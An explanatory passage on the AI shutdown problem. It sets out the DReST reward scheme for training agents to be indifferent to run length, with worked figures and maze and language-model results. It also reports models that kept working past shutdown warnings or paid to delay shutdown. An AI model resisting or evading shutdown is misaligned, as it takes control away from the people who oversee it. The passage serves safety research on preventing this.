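Another approach aims to ensure that people can still switch an agent off even if it ends up with the wrong goal. An agent with almost any goal may have a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose that agents should have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent would prefer a better run to a worse one of the same length, but would choose at random between a short run and a long one.

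No reward for a single run can teach this, because a single run can't show whether the agent chose its length at random. Thornley and colleagues therefore let the agent repeat the same task many times and lower the reward for lengths that it has already chosen often. They call this DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". In a maze with coins, the reward for collecting a coin is

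λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The current run is number i in the series, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, and k is the number of possible lengths. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent always collects everything it can. If its first two runs were long, a third long run earns 0.9^(2−1) = 0.9, while a short one earns 0.9^(0−1), or about 1.11. Over four runs, an agent that always chooses the long run earns 3.70, and one that tosses a coin each time earns 4.01 on average. Alternating would earn slightly more, but the agent can't do this because it can't tell from its observations which run it is in.

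Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that the best policy for any series of more than one run chooses evenly between short and long runs and collects as much as possible in each. The formula doesn't seem to support this for long series. Over 64 runs with λ = 0.9, an agent that picks the long run 70% of the time earns about 67.6 on average, compared with 66.9 for an even split, because the rarer length becomes so valuable towards the end. The difference is small, and the trained agents still came very close to an even split.

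In the main experiment, a button in the maze let the agent delay its shutdown by four steps and reach a more valuable coin. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
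|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The designers need a record of earlier run lengths and an estimate of m, neither of which an ordinary reward uses. The estimate can be rough, since in another maze, where they didn't adjust for m, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one run length offered ten times as much as the other.

An agent that chooses lengths at random in training won't necessarily resist shutdown at random later. In the real world, an agent can usually only change the probability of an early shutdown, and doing so takes some effort. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with no preference between lengths won't make that effort, just as it would be odd to decide something by tossing a coin and then work to bias the coin. Their argument depends on further assumptions about how advanced agents choose.

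A follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), tested this prediction on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models were trained on 2,048 questions that offered a good and a bad option of each length, then tested on new questions in which they could pay to make it more likely that shutdown came later. DReST training reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. A general tendency to answer at random doesn't explain Llama's drop, because it would have moved the probability towards 50%. But Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so had no cost, so it had partly learned to avoid options that delay shutdown altogether.

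In mazes they hadn't trained in, neural-network agents trained with DReST collected 11% to 18% more of the available coins than ordinary agents, possibly because random choices kept them from memorising the training mazes. This measure of usefulness doesn't count what an agent loses by choosing a short run. In the original maze, the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one, so an agent that splits its runs evenly between the two averages 2.5 instead of 3. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance considerably, and doubts that existing evidence of resistance justifies that loss. In one study he discusses, three of 13 models kept working past a shutdown warning 88% to 95% of the time. A clear instruction to comply reduced this to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

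Thornley and colleagues expect neutral agents to be useful in practice because they would rarely get to choose a run length outright, but nobody has tested this yet. A neutral agent might also create other agents that do resist shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that neutrality doesn't rule this out, but notes that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing.
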